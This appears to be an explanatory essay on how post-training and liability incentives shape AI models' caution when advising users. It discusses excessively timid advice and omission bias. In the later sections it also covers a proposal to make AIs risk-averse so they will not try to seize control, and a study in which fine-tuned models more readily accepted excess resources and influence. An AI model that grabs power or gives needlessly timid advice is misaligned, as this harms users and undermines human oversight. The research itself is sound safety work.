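The models' altruism depended partly on whether it required action. The researchers varied whether the altruistic option meant making a change or doing nothing. For someone who hates a job that helps many people, for example, the altruistic option is to stay, which requires no change. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, people chose the altruistic option about half the time in either case. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it did not.

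The second study, with 474 people, also found a bias toward answering "no", whichever way the researchers put the question. Suppose a model answers "yes" to "Should I quit?" 30% of the time and "no" to "Should I stay?" 50% of the time. The change in wording alone then raises the share of answers that recommend quitting by 20 percentage points.

In the third study, Cheung and colleagues recruited another 491 people and adapted everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. One dilemma involved leaving an important call to help a roommate. The gap between the two wordings averaged 4.6 points for people and between 9.8 and 33.7 points for the four models. The models showed omission bias in these dilemmas too.

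A model that tends to say no can look cautious when a user asks "Should I take the job?" and bold when the user asks "Should I turn it down?" This tendency cannot explain the Waterloo result, because it would have reduced agreement with both existing and new plans.

Omission bias, the tendency to judge harm from acting as worse than harm from not acting, is closer to what people mean by excessive caution. However, it concerns who or what causes a harm rather than how uncertain the outcome is. Doctors in the flu experiments tended to show the opposite bias when advising patients, favouring treatment.

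### Where the biases came from

The fourth study compared a version of Llama 3.1 that had only been pretrained, the ordinary chat version, and Centaur, a version trained further on people's choices in psychology experiments. Only the chat version showed strong omission and yes–no biases.

This is fairly good evidence that chat training produced the biases in Llama. The pretrained version was trained on much the same text but didn't have them, and Centaur shows that further training does not always create them. But the comparison covers only one family of models, and chat training has several stages, any of which could be responsible. Maier told Dolan that asking people to rate a model's answers is not enough to catch such biases. A rater who sees only one wording of a question cannot tell that the other wording would have produced the opposite advice.

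The four models date from around 2024, and later research has complicated both findings. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) points out that an ordinary yes-or-no question cannot separate a model's verdict from the word it uses or from where that word appears in the prompt. If the prompt ends with "Answer yes or no", a model that tends to pick the last option will answer "no" more often, whatever its verdict. In the first version of the paper, from July 2026, Huang attributed the bias to the order and wording of the answers, not to changes in moral judgement. If that is right, the bias may matter less when a chatbot gives advice in several paragraphs than when it must reply with one word.

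Reasoning models also seem more likely to endorse action, at least in thought experiments. Pfeffer and colleagues (2025) used two versions of the trolley problem, which asks whether to act so that one person dies instead of several. The reasoning models endorsed acting more often than GPT-4o did, and a later replication found the same pattern. But trolley problems are very different from everyday requests for advice, and the Waterloo researchers found status quo bias even in newer models.

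### Following advice and benefiting from it

Biased advice from chatbots would do little harm if people ignored it. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) tested whether people follow a chatbot's advice, in a trial at the UK AI Security Institute. They randomly assigned 2,302 British adults to talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes, either about a problem with health, work or relationships or, in the control group, about hobbies and interests. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group, where the chatbot also tended to offer suggestions.

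Participants were no less likely to report following advice when it was more consequential or harder to reverse. More than 60% said they had followed even the advice that an automated grader rated as high-stakes. Some may have wanted to appear cooperative or remembered doing more than they did.

The advice did not make people happier than a chat about hobbies did. Immediately afterwards, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than the control group, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. People who followed the advice reported greater improvements in well-being than those who didn't, but the same was true in the control group. People who are ready to make changes may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better.

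The number of users who follow a chatbot's advice or say it helped is therefore a poor measure of how well it serves them. People may also follow advice because it flatters them. Luettgau and colleagues found that flattery was associated with following the advice, although sycophancy as a whole was not.

The trial also included a rough test of added caution. Half the participants with a problem talked to a version of GPT-4o whose instructions emphasised safety and established psychological practice. That version gave less advice, but participants were about as likely to follow the advice and reported similar well-being. The version was no less likely to generate potentially harmful advice, though there was little room for improvement because only 0.09% of all messages contained any. A filter removed harmful messages in every group, so the trial could not show whether the safer instructions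 would have protected people without the filter.

These results do not show whether bolder advice would have been better for the participants. Most of them discussed fairly minor problems, and two or three weeks is too short to learn whether someone should have changed careers. Researchers could test this by randomly giving people facing the same kind of decision either bolder or more cautious advice, then following them long enough to see how their choices turn out. They would need to record income, health and regrets as well as mood, and to count what people lost by not making a change.

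## How does post-training change a model's attitude to risk?

Post-training makes high-scoring answers more common, so it can make a model more or less cautious depending on what the scoring rewards. If raters notice harm more readily than missed benefits, the assistant becomes cautious. If the training rewards correct calculation, the assistant moves towards maximizing expected value, as many reasoning models have. Researchers have also changed models' risk attitudes with further training, though mostly in small models that chose between gambles.

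### Why RLHF is risk-neutral about reward

RLHF is an optimisation problem. As Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, write it, the training looks for the model π with the highest value of

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The first term is the average score the reward model gives to the model's answers to users' prompts. The second term penalizes moving away from π_ref, the model before this stage. KL divergence measures the distance by comparing how likely the new and old models are to give the new model's answers, and β sets the size of the penalty.

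This formula includes only the average reward, so two ways of answering with the same average are equally good, even if one sometimes gets a terrible score. RLHF is therefore risk-neutral about reward. It can encourage caution about users' money or health only if the scores reward that caution.

Suppose an assistant can answer questions about changing jobs in a bold or a cautious style. Cautious answers always score 6. Bold answers score 8, except in the 5% of cases where a rater sees harm in the advice and gives −50. Bold answers then average 0.95 × 8 − 0.05 × 50 = 5.1, so training favours caution. If the rate of harm ratings were 3%, bold answers would average 6.3 and training would favour them instead. The two styles break even at a rate of about 3.4%.

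The penalty term determines how far training shifts the model's answers. At the optimum, training multiplies the odds of a cautious answer by e^(0.9/β), where 0.9 is the gap between the two averages. If the starting model used each style half the time, a β of 1 would raise the share of cautious answers to 71%, and a β of 0.2 would raise it to 99%. A slight preference among raters can therefore turn a model that gives mixed advice into one that nearly always gives the same advice.

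The assistant in this example cannot tell which bold answers will get −50. If it could, it would be cautious in those cases and bold in the rest, and would average 7.9. Some of the caution that RLHF produces may therefore come from limited knowledge, and better models might lose it even if raters' preferences stayed the same.

In post-training, reward plays the role that utility plays in expected utility theory. If raters score advice by how well the user would fare, and add fewer points for a second £20,000 of income than for the first, a model that maximises average reward will be risk-averse about money. That could be appropriate, since most users also value the second £20,000 less than the first.

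### What raters can see

Raters judge the text of an answer and rarely learn what happened to anyone who followed it. A rater can easily picture a user out of work after an assistant tells her to leave her job, but an answer telling her to stay doesn't describe the career she might have had if she had left.

If raters notice more of the harm than of the missed benefit, the effect is like that of a harm weight. Suppose they notice 80% of the expected harm in a piece of advice but only 20% of the expected benefit it gives up. They then behave as though harm counted four times as much as benefit, even if each of them means to weigh the two equally. The start-up's expected benefit is only twice its expected harm, so the assistant would learn to advise against it.

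Ratings could also make a model less cautious, because raters may enjoy decisive answers or mark down an assistant that keeps sending people to a professional. Developers' written rules influence which answers score highly too. Rating the outcome of the advice instead of its text would solve the problem in principle, but it can take years to find out whether someone should have changed careers. In mathematics, a program can check the answer at once, which may be why the mathematics-trained Qwen model in Ge and colleagues' study stayed closer to expected value than the ordinary assistant did.

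### Training against the worst answers

A developer can also make the training itself risk-averse. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average result in the worst fraction α of cases. The earlier figures for the worst 5% of outcomes from two savings plans were CVaRs. The table shows CVaRs for the scores in the example above.

| Share of worst cases counted (α) | Bold, harm seen in 5% of cases | Bold, harm seen in 2% of cases | Cautious |
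|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (ordinary average) | 5.1 | 6.8 | 6 |
| 50% | 2.2 | 5.7 | 6 |
| 20% | −6.5 | 2.2 | 6 |
| 10% | −21 | −3.6 | 6 |
| 5% | −50 | −15.2 | 6 |

When raters see harm in 2% of cases, ordinary RLHF favours the bold style, but training on the worst half of cases favours the cautious one. Training on the worst 10% (α = 10%) favours the bold style only if raters see harm in fewer than about one case in 290.

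Risk-averse RLHF, which Liu and colleagues credit to Chaudhary and colleagues (2024), replaces the average reward in the RLHF formula with conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over only the worst outcomes. Training ranks several of the model's answers by reward and updates the model based on the lowest-scoring ones. The developer has to choose α, which sets the share of outcomes that count as the worst, in advance and train a separate model for each value.

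The 2026 method trains one model for a whole range of values. During training, each prompt comes with a randomly chosen α, and a small added network uses it to adjust some of the model's parameters. A second network estimates the cut-off below which an answer counts as bad. The training relies on the fact that CVaR equals the highest value, over all possible cut-offs, of

cut-off − (average shortfall below the cut-off ÷ α).

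In the first column of the table, the best cut-off at an α of 10% is 8. One bold answer in twenty falls 58 points short of it, so the average shortfall is 2.9, which gives 8 − 2.9 ÷ 0.1 = −21. Whoever runs the model can choose any α after training. Liu and colleagues suggest low values for uses such as medical advice and higher ones for casual conversation.

The main tests of the method used a very small model, with 70 million parameters, on tasks such as completing film reviews and avoiding harmful replies. On the harmful-reply task, where higher scores are safer, the worst 20% of the adjustable model's answers averaged 8.54, compared with 8.58 for a model trained specifically for that setting. An untrained model with the desired risk level stated in its prompt scored only 0.98, so the adjustable model's score came almost entirely from its training.

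On the same task, caution appeared to have no downside, but the scorer measured only harmfulness, and an unhelpful reply can be harmless. A model trained on the worst 10% of its answers scored higher on its worst 20% of answers than one trained on the worst 90% (8.48 against 5.57). It also scored higher on the worst 80% (9.14 against 8.74), where one might have expected caution to lower its score.

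CVaR training would not necessarily make advice cautious for the user either, because it guards against low scores rather than bad outcomes. It reduces the spread in scores between different answers to the same prompt. A model that told every user to put all her savings into one share, and got the same mediocre score each time, would have no spread to reduce. And if raters gave their worst scores to answers that missed emergencies or wasted opportunities, CVaR training would make the model bolder in those situations.

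### Fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless answers

Ouyang and colleagues gave 50 models five risk tasks. Models that placed higher in a public safety ranking tended to take less risk, although the safety ranking explained only about 9% of the variation in how models ranked for risk. To test whether safety training causes caution, they then fine-tuned five models: GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 1.5B and Mistral 7B.

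The training set had 178 pairs of answers, about 60 each for harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty. Each pair had a good answer and a bad one. For example, the good answer to a request for help making a bomb is a refusal. Ouyang and colleagues trained on three-quarters of the pairs and kept the rest for validation. They made a separate version of Mistral for each quality, and a version of every model combining all three.

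The table shows Mistral's average answers. The options in Eckel and Grossman's menu are numbered from 1 (safest) to 6 (riskiest). In the last task, the model divided money between a share fund and government bonds.

| Task | Original | Harmless | Helpful | Honest | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to take risks, 0–10 | 6.28 | 6.27 | 7.02 | 6.03 | 4.05 |
| Stake out of $10 | 5.65 | 3.62 | 4.71 | 3.77 | 1.05 |
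| Stake out of $100 | 58.75 | 39.02 | 49.35 | 52.70 | 0 |
| Choice from the menu, 1–6 | 4.50 | 4.05 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Amount in the share fund, 0–10 | 5.84 | 5.40 | 6.92 | 6.26 | 3.49 |

The combined version was the most cautious, or tied for it, in every row, and it answered "risk-averse" all 100 times it was asked to describe itself. The versions trained on one quality are harder to interpret. The helpful one picked a safer option from the menu than the original did, but it put more money into shares and rated itself as more willing to take risks. Training for helpfulness alone or honesty alone therefore did not make the model more cautious on every measure.

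The ethics score is the percentage of test pairs on which the model preferred the good reply. Across the five models, a ten-point rise in this score was associated with a fall of 81 cents in the stake out of $10, about 0.45 points in the self-rating and about 0.26 points in the share-fund task. Ouyang and colleagues summarise these results as a 2% to 8% drop in risk appetite for each 10% rise in ethics.

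Those figures are less precise than they look. Each estimate uses more than 2,000 answers from only five models, so there are only five changes in the ethics score to compare. GPT-4o adds almost nothing to the comparison, because it already scored above 90% and its scores for helpfulness and honesty fell slightly after the training.

The score is also a doubtful measure of ethics. The original Mistral preferred the good reply 47% to 56% of the time and the original Llama 49% to 59%, about as often as random picking would. Meta had already trained Llama 3.1 to behave well as an assistant, so it's unlikely to favor good and bad replies about bomb-making equally. The model probably scored near 50% because it handled the test format badly, and the rise to around 90% or more may be partly due to learning the format.

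### Caution or a stuck answer?

The original Mistral's choices from the menu varied a good deal over its 100 attempts, but the helpful, honest and combined versions chose option B every time. The averages in the table don't show this loss of variety.

The combined version seems to have been repeating an answer rather than weighing the gambles. Ouyang and colleagues told each version to act as a risk-loving, risk-neutral or risk-averse agent, and the combined version still chose option B every time, whatever the instruction. They take this as evidence that alignment creates a lasting aversion to risk. But option B is only the second-safest choice, and a model with a strong dislike of risk should have moved to option A, the safest, when told to be risk-averse.

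If the model has no other wealth, constant relative risk aversion would have it stake the same share of $10 and $100. It staked $1.05 of the $10, which implies a coefficient of relative risk aversion (r) of about 0.6. It staked none of the $100, which implies an infinite r, because the bet has a positive average return and anyone with a finite r would risk at least a few cents. Its choice from the menu implies an r between 1.16 and 3.46.

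*How Ethical Should AI Be?* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2024), an earlier version of the study, used a different bet, with an even chance of doubling the stake or losing it. That bet is fair, so a risk-averse player would stake nothing. Yet all 30 models staked something, with averages ranging from $0.71 out of $10 to the full $10. A model that always staked $5 would look more cautious than one that averaged $7, but it would not be risk-averse and might simply be picking the middle number.

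The combined version's self-rating did not get stuck, and it went up or down as instructed. Its share-fund allocation also varied, and the fall from 5.84 to 3.49 matches a rise in r from about 2.6 to 4.3 in Merton's formula. So the training probably did make Mistral somewhat more cautious, but the largest effects, in the stakes and the menu, are the most likely to come from a stuck answer.

Some of the change could have come from fine-tuning itself rather than its ethical content. Ouyang and colleagues compared each trained model with the original, not with a copy trained on the same number of examples unrelated to ethics. After the training, Mistral's score fell from 70% to 17% on a test of recognising sentiment and from 33% to 10% on riddles, so it may also have become worse at comparing gambles.

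The experiment also used supervised fine-tuning, not RLHF, and it trained models that were already finished assistants on very few examples. It therefore measures how a little extra training changes a chatbot, while the caution of commercial chatbots comes from much longer training on many more examples.

### Forecasts after fine-tuning

Ouyang and colleagues also tested whether the fine-tuning affected economic forecasts. Each version of Mistral received transcripts of conference calls in which large American companies discussed their results between 2015 and 2019. It then predicted how each company's capital spending would change over the next year, on a scale from −1 (a substantial decrease) to 1 (a substantial increase).

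The original Mistral's forecasts averaged 0.124, compared with 0.050 for the harmless version, 0.043 for the helpful one, 0.009 for the honest one and 0.001 for the combined one. The versions trained on a single quality were better than the original at predicting what companies actually spent two quarters later, but the combined version's forecasts had no reliable link with that spending. Ouyang and colleagues conclude that a little alignment improves forecasts but too much makes them overly conservative, which could lead firms that rely on them to invest too little.

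However, a forecast is a belief about what a company will do, so an analyst's attitude to risk should not affect it. The combined version's average is close to zero because it had mostly stopped making forecasts. At least half of its scores were exactly zero, which stood for both "no change" and "no information is provided".

GPT-4o's ethics score and attitude to risk hardly changed after the fine-tuning, yet its forecasts still fell to nearly zero in a smaller test on 500 transcripts, as the other four models' forecasts did. Becoming more ethical or more risk-averse can hardly explain GPT-4o's drop. A more likely cause is that a small set of short, careful replies taught the models to say less.

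A model that answers "no information" when a transcript does contain some is still a danger for advice, because it has become less useful and a user might mistake its answer for caution.

### Before and after instruction tuning

Developers often release both a pretrained model and an instruction-tuned version, which has been post-trained to follow requests. Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, compared such pairs from the Llama and Qwen families. They gave each model a 13-question test that financial planners use to measure risk tolerance, in which bolder answers score higher. They also told each model to answer boldly or cautiously. In a separate task, they had the models choose between pairs of lotteries and looked for the utility curve that best predicted their choices.

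| Model | Usual score | Told to be bold | Told to be cautious | Choices the best curve predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, pretrained | 27.8 | 31.2 | 21.4 | 70% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 25.6 | 42.2 | 14.7 | 94% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, pretrained | 26.9 | 38.2 | 17.9 | 75% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, instruction-tuned | 22.7 | 44.6 | 15.9 | 83% |
| Qwen2.5 Math 7B | 27.8 | 33.3 | 25.0 | 74% |
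| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 24.9 | 31.4 | 21.5 | 60% |

Instruction tuning lowered the usual score by two to four points, a small move towards caution that left both models in the test's "average" band. It had a much larger effect on how far the models followed instructions about risk, widening the gap between the bold and cautious scores from 10 to 27 points for Llama and from 20 to 29 for Qwen. Mistral changed in the opposite direction, and its combined version largely ignored such instructions. Ordinary post-training, which covers a wide variety of requests, seems to make a model's stated attitude easier to adjust, while training on a narrow set of examples can stop it from changing.

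Instruction tuning also made the models' choices more coherent. For the pretrained Llama, the curve predicted 70% of choices between two lotteries, where random guessing would get 50%, so it describes the model poorly and its r means little. After instruction tuning, the best curve predicted 94% of Llama's choices. Wang and colleagues warn that earlier studies often interpreted such curves without checking how well they fitted. They also found that the best-fitting curves often did not have the steadily flattening shape of ordinary risk aversion.

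Wang and colleagues describe the last two models in the table as "RLHF-aligned" and conclude that RLHF makes choices less coherent. But one is a model specialised in mathematics, and the other was trained to imitate the answers of DeepSeek's reasoning model. Neither is a good example of an assistant trained on human ratings, so the comparison provides little evidence about the effect of RLHF.

In the second half of the study, the researchers chose a utility curve, generated lottery choices from it, and trained models on those choices. This changed the models' attitudes more reliably than giving them instructions or putting sample choices in the prompt. A developer could therefore choose a model's attitude to gambles instead of accepting whatever emerges from ratings.

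Post-training can also create leanings other than risk aversion, as chat training seems to have done with Llama's omission bias.

### The case for models that are careful with their own resources

Some researchers want to make AI systems risk-averse for a reason unrelated to advice. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, argues that risk aversion could protect people from an AI system whose goals differ from theirs. If such a system had a 50% chance of seizing control of the world, and valued every extra unit of resources equally, it would want more than half of everything in return for cooperating, which is more than anyone could offer.

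A risk-averse system would settle for far less. Forethought recommends constant absolute risk aversion, with the utility function

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw),

where w is the system's wealth in dollars and α now stands for its degree of risk aversion. Utility can never exceed 1, however large w becomes. With an α of 0.01, a system that expects a rebellion to succeed half the time, and trusts people to keep their promises 51% of the time, would cooperate for about $394. The argument requires the system to consider payment more likely than a successful rebellion, so it doesn't cover a system that is almost certain to win.

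The proposal concerns the system's own resources. Forethought argues that a system can be careful with its own money and still take sensible risks with a user's. It compares this to a hedge fund, which designs bonuses so that traders who are cautious with their personal savings will trade boldly for the fund. A developer could pay the system according to how well it follows the user's attitude to risk.

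If the system's own attitude did spill over into advice, the damage would depend on α. The start-up in the earlier example offers an even chance of £80,000 or £20,000. If the same curve applied to pounds of income, an adviser with an α of 0.01 would value that gamble at £20,069, barely more than its worst outcome, and would recommend almost any secure job instead. With an α of 0.000001, the adviser would value it at about £49,550, close to the average of £50,000. Forethought thinks this lower α could still be enough for safety, although the necessary payment would rise to about $3.9 million. A developer worried about timid advice therefore has good reason to choose mild risk aversion, which would barely affect choices about a person's salary but would still produce very strong caution at the scale of the world economy.

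Forethought also suggests that the training could change a model's character more broadly. In one theory of post-training, a model learns many characters from its pretraining text, and further training selects among them. Rewarding risk-averse choices might then select a character who is generally timid or unambitious, or who dwells on bets that went wrong. Such a character could give timid advice even without training on advice.

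### From small gambles to enormous ones

The safety argument depends on whether caution learned with small sums carries over to enormous stakes, because nobody can safely train a model by offering it a real chance to take over the world. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) tested this with hypothetical gambles in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*. They trained models on prizes of up to $100, then gave them choices between a safe option labelled "Cooperate" and a risky one with a vastly larger prize.

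Before training, Qwen3 8B chose to cooperate about 2% of the time. The rate afterwards depended on the training method.

| Method | Rate of cooperation at enormous stakes |
|---|---|
| No training | about 2% |
| Activation steering (changing the model's internal activity directly) | 39% |
| Direct preference optimisation (training on pairs of better and worse answers) | 52% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | about 70% |

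The caution models learned in training carried over to prizes up to 10^98 times larger than the training prizes. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it is still too unreliable for safety, because even the best-trained models chose the risky option about 30% of the time.

In the same experiment, the caution that the models learned about money partly carried over to computing time, lives saved and, most importantly for advice, a user's money. Training a model on its own gambles may therefore change how it treats a user's gambles, at least if the model is small. No one has tested whether larger models treat the two separately, or would do so if their training included examples of bolder choices for users.

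A reward model can learn to penalise too much caution as well as too little, if someone supplies examples of both. Zhang and colleagues trained one to recognise reasoning with a particular degree of risk aversion, and it scored that reasoning above both risk-neutral and excessively cautious alternatives in 99.6% of comparisons. Ordinary raters who never see the consequences of a missed opportunity may supply few examples of excessive caution.

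### Fine-tuning on risky and prudent financial advice

Training a model on advice can also change how the model itself behaves. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5 9B on answers to 6,000 financial questions. One version of each model learned from risky advice, and the other from prudent advice on the same questions. Kaplan then asked the models about situations where they could gain more resources, access or influence than their task required, and recorded how often they declined.

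Llama declined 41 percentage points less often after the risky advice than after the prudent advice. Qwen declined 6 points less often, but the difference was not reliable after Kaplan excluded replies that took no position. The prudent advice had no detectable effect, although the test could have missed a change of up to about 8 points in Llama.

Qwen's smaller shift may partly be because it reasoned before answering. In a parallel experiment, Kaplan trained Qwen on medical advice that was three-quarters harmful. With reasoning switched on, it declined extra resources about as often as a version trained only on correct advice, but with reasoning switched off, it declined 30 points less often. A risk test that lets a model reason could likewise miss an attitude that appears when a user wants a quick reply.

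These tests measured self-interest, acceptance of human control and compliance with harmful requests. They did not measure whether the models had become more willing to gamble, or whether the prudent advice had made them too cautious. The results still matter to developers who want to correct timid advice, because the obvious remedy is to train on bolder examples.

Kaplan's results are weaker evidence against that remedy than they may seem. The risky answers came from a collection that other researchers had designed to be harmful, and a model may learn from them that it is an assistant that doesn't care what happens to people. Advising a 30-year-old with a secure job to put most of her pension into shares is also bold, but a conscientious planner might do it. Separating the effects of boldness and carelessness would require a third group of models, trained on advice that is both bold and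 good for the user.

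## When does a developer gain from more caution than users want?

Developers can adjust a model's caution in post-training. A developer has a reason to want more caution than its users do when its share of the harm from bad advice is larger than its share of the benefit from good advice.

### A small model of the incentive

Suppose a piece of advice brings a user a benefit b and, with probability p, causes harm h. On average, the user gains from it if

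b > p × h.

The developer receives a share s of the benefit, for example through subscription fees. It bears a share t of the harm through compensation, legal costs and damage to its reputation. It gains from giving the advice only if

s × b > t × p × h, which is the same as b > (t ÷ s) × p × h.

The developer's harm weight is therefore t ÷ s.

Suppose a chatbot could recommend a treatment that saves a user $200 in doctor's fees and lost wages but, in 1 case in 100,000, causes an injury valued at $5 million. The expected harm is $50, so the user gains $150 on average. If the developer receives 0.5% of the benefit and bears 20% of the harm, it earns $1 and expects to lose $10. Its harm weight is 40 (20% / 0.5%), and it would want the chatbot to recommend the treatment only if the benefit were at least $2,000.

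This developer is risk-neutral about its own money. But someone who saw only the chatbot's advice might think that the model was extremely risk-averse.

The incentive sometimes favours action. In the earlier chest-pain example, the user should go to the emergency department if the probability of an emergency is above 1%. A developer with a harm weight of 40 for missed emergencies would want to send her if it is above about 0.025%, or 1 in 4,000. The developer prefers whichever option is less likely to get it blamed, which may be an unnecessary hospital visit or staying in a dull job.

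### What widens the gap

Harm from following advice is easier to trace than a missed benefit. A user who stays in her job on a chatbot's advice, like a rater judging that advice, rarely finds out how leaving would have turned out. But a user who leaves on its advice and ends up unemployed has a record of the conversation.

A court could in principle solve the problem by holding developers liable only for unreasonable advice. Recommending the $200 treatment is reasonable, so the developer would pay nothing if it went wrong, and t would be close to zero. But a developer cannot be sure that a court will find the advice reasonable, especially when the judge or jury sees an injured person.

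The way courts set damages can also make mistakes too expensive. Porat (2007), in *Offsetting risks*, imagines a doctor choosing between two treatments that each have a 10% chance of causing harm, which would be 5,000 with treatment A and 4,000 with treatment B. Choosing A over B adds only 100 to the expected harm. But if the doctor negligently chooses A and the harm occurs, he must pay the full 5,000, so his expected liability is 500, five times the risk he added.

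Porat explains that courts consider both risks when deciding whether the doctor was negligent, but ignore the avoided risk when setting damages. He would reduce the damages to 1,000, which would lower the expected liability to 100.

Scale also makes rare harms much more visible. A doctor who recommended the $200 treatment to 1,000 patients would have about a 1% chance of seeing the injury. If a chatbot recommended it to a million users, about ten would be injured, and the chance of no injuries would be less than 1 in 20,000. OpenAI put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week in its April 2025 statement *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

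Scale alone does not change the harm weight, because the benefits grow with the harms. The million users would gain $150 million in total, and having so many users may even be a reason to advise by expected value. But each of the ten injuries could become a news story, while the million users saving $200 each would not. If one story makes people distrust everything the developer sells, the harm to the developer could be far larger than any compensation it pays.

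### What narrows it

Most harmed users may never recover anything from a developer. The table shows how the harm weight in the example changes, assuming each harmed user recovers either full compensation or nothing and the developer has no other costs.

| Harmed users who recover full compensation | Harm weight | Benefit the developer requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 40 | $2,000 |
| 1 in 50 | 4 | $200 |
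| 1 in 200 | 1 | $50 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.2 | $10 |

In the last row, the developer would gain from recommending a treatment worth only $10 to the user, even though its expected harm is $50. A developer that seldom pays for harm therefore has reason to want less caution than users do.

Developers can use contracts to limit their liability. According to *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026), many providers of AI legal services include broad liability waivers in their terms and describe their products as "legal information" or "self-help" tools, even though the products effectively give advice. Such disclaimers can protect the company without making the advice more cautious.

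*How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?* (Courtemanche and Garuccio, 2026) cites a survey in which 31% of American doctors had been sued at some point in their careers. More than 70% of the cases led to no compensation. Even a doctor who pays nothing loses time and may suffer stress and a damaged reputation, so the low rate of payment understates the harm of being sued.

Competition narrows the gap between the caution that benefits a developer and the caution users want if users notice that a rival's advice is more useful. They can easily tell when a chatbot refuses to answer, but it's much harder to tell whether a direct answer was too cautious.

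Liability for wrongly reassuring someone would also help. Suppose the $200 benefit came from preventing an illness, and the developer had to bear 20% of the harm if its model advised against the treatment and the user fell ill. The developer's harm weight would fall from 40 to 0.20 ÷ (0.005 + 0.20), or about 0.98, so its interests would almost match the user's. This works only when missing the benefit is a harm someone can sue over, and a user is unlikely to win compensation for the start-up salary she never earned.

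### Doctors who fear lawsuits

Doctors practice defensive medicine when they make treatment decisions to avoid being sued rather than to help the patient. They may order unnecessary tests or avoid risky procedures that would have been worthwhile. Research on defensive medicine is the best available test of whether liability makes advisers too cautious, because laws have changed doctors' liability at different times in different places.

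In *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?*, Kessler and McClellan (1996) studied elderly Americans treated for serious heart disease in 1984, 1987 and 1990. Reforms that directly reduced doctors' liability lowered medical spending by 5% to 9% without substantially affecting deaths or complications. If patients did about as well with less treatment, some of the treatment was probably defensive, meant to protect doctors from lawsuits.

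Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, compared active-duty members of the American armed forces with dependents and military retirees. Active-duty members cannot sue over treatment by military doctors on a base, but they can sue if a civilian hospital treats them. Dependents and retirees can sue in either place. Comparing the two groups both on and off base separates the effect of immunity from other differences between military and civilian hospitals. The researchers also used the closure of some base hospitals, which moved active-duty patients to places where they could sue.

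Doctors' immunity from lawsuits reduced inpatient spending by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients' health. Patients who could not sue also had 22% less diagnostic testing, according to NBER's summary of the study, *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018). Frakes and Gruber call their evidence "suggestive". Military doctors are more likely than other doctors to be salaried, and active-duty patients are healthier than average, so the effect could differ elsewhere.

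Later research on the reforms themselves is less clear. A Cato Institute research brief on nine states that limited malpractice damages between 2002 and 2005 found that the limits had no significant effect on hospital spending for Medicare patients, and that spending directed by doctors rose by 4% to 5%. When the researchers reexamined the 1980s reforms with more control variables, the fall in spending that Kessler and McClellan had found shrank almost to zero.

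A rise in spending does not rule out defensive medicine, because doctors who worry less about lawsuits may take on riskier patients and procedures. For example, Courtemanche and Garuccio report that a second study by Frakes and Gruber found more caesarean sections when military patients could not sue. In MD+DI's *What If We Couldn't Sue Our Doctors for Malpractice?*, Gruber explains that doctors who worry about "errors of commission" may treat patients less. Heart patients seem to show the opposite effect. Cardiovascular Business describes a study in which doctors in states with damage limits were less likely to perform invasive heart tests and procedures. The researchers concluded that doctors with a lower risk of being sued "tolerate greater clinical uncertainty".

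Courtemanche and Garuccio reviewed more than 100 pieces of evidence on malpractice reforms and concluded that limits on damages for pain and suffering generally reduce the amount of care without making patients worse off. But they found no clear effect on diagnostic tests, the best-known form of defensive medicine, or on childbirth. For childbirth, ten results showed less use of intensive procedures, ten showed more and 30 showed no detectable change. A few studies also found more deaths from complications or more safety incidents after such limits, so some of the care that lawsuits encourage may be useful.

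Fear of being sued can matter more than the financial cost of a lawsuit. Fang, Li and Xiang (2025), in *Fear and Defensive Medicine*, matched lawsuit records with insurance claims in a Chinese city. After a lawsuit, doctors rejected more high-risk patients, performed fewer operations and ordered more tests, but their patients did no better. Doctors reacted similarly whether their hospital won or lost, and far more strongly after a violent assault on a colleague. The effects disappeared within ten weeks.

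These studies support the claim that doctors who may be blamed for harm become more cautious than their patients need. But the effects on spending are modest, and far smaller than one would expect from a harm weight of 40. Doctors also have other reasons to recommend care, including fees, habit and concern for the patient, and they usually carry insurance.

It is unclear whether developers would react more or less strongly than doctors. A company may be less prone to panic than a surgeon whose colleague has just been sued. But if it retrains its model in response to a scandal, the change affects every user at once and may last well beyond ten weeks.

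### How much of the harm should a developer pay for?

One simple solution, based on the small model, is to make the developer's share of the harm equal to its share of the benefit. Robert Cooter and Ariel Porat, who study the economics of law, make a related argument in *Drivers, Doctors, and Liability Externalities*. A driver who negligently breaks someone's leg pays the same damages as a doctor who does so. But even careful drivers impose risks on other people without paying for them, while doctors bring patients benefits worth more than their fees. They therefore argue that the driver should pay more than the doctor.

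However, a developer with little liability also has little reason to improve its product. Suppose it could halve the risk of injury from the $200 treatment by making the chatbot better at recognising who should avoid it. This would spare a million users $25 million of expected harm in total. A developer that bore 0.5% of the harm would save $125,000, while one that bore 20% would save $5 million. The developer with the lower share has the right incentive when deciding whether to recommend the treatment, but too little incentive to make the recommendation safer.

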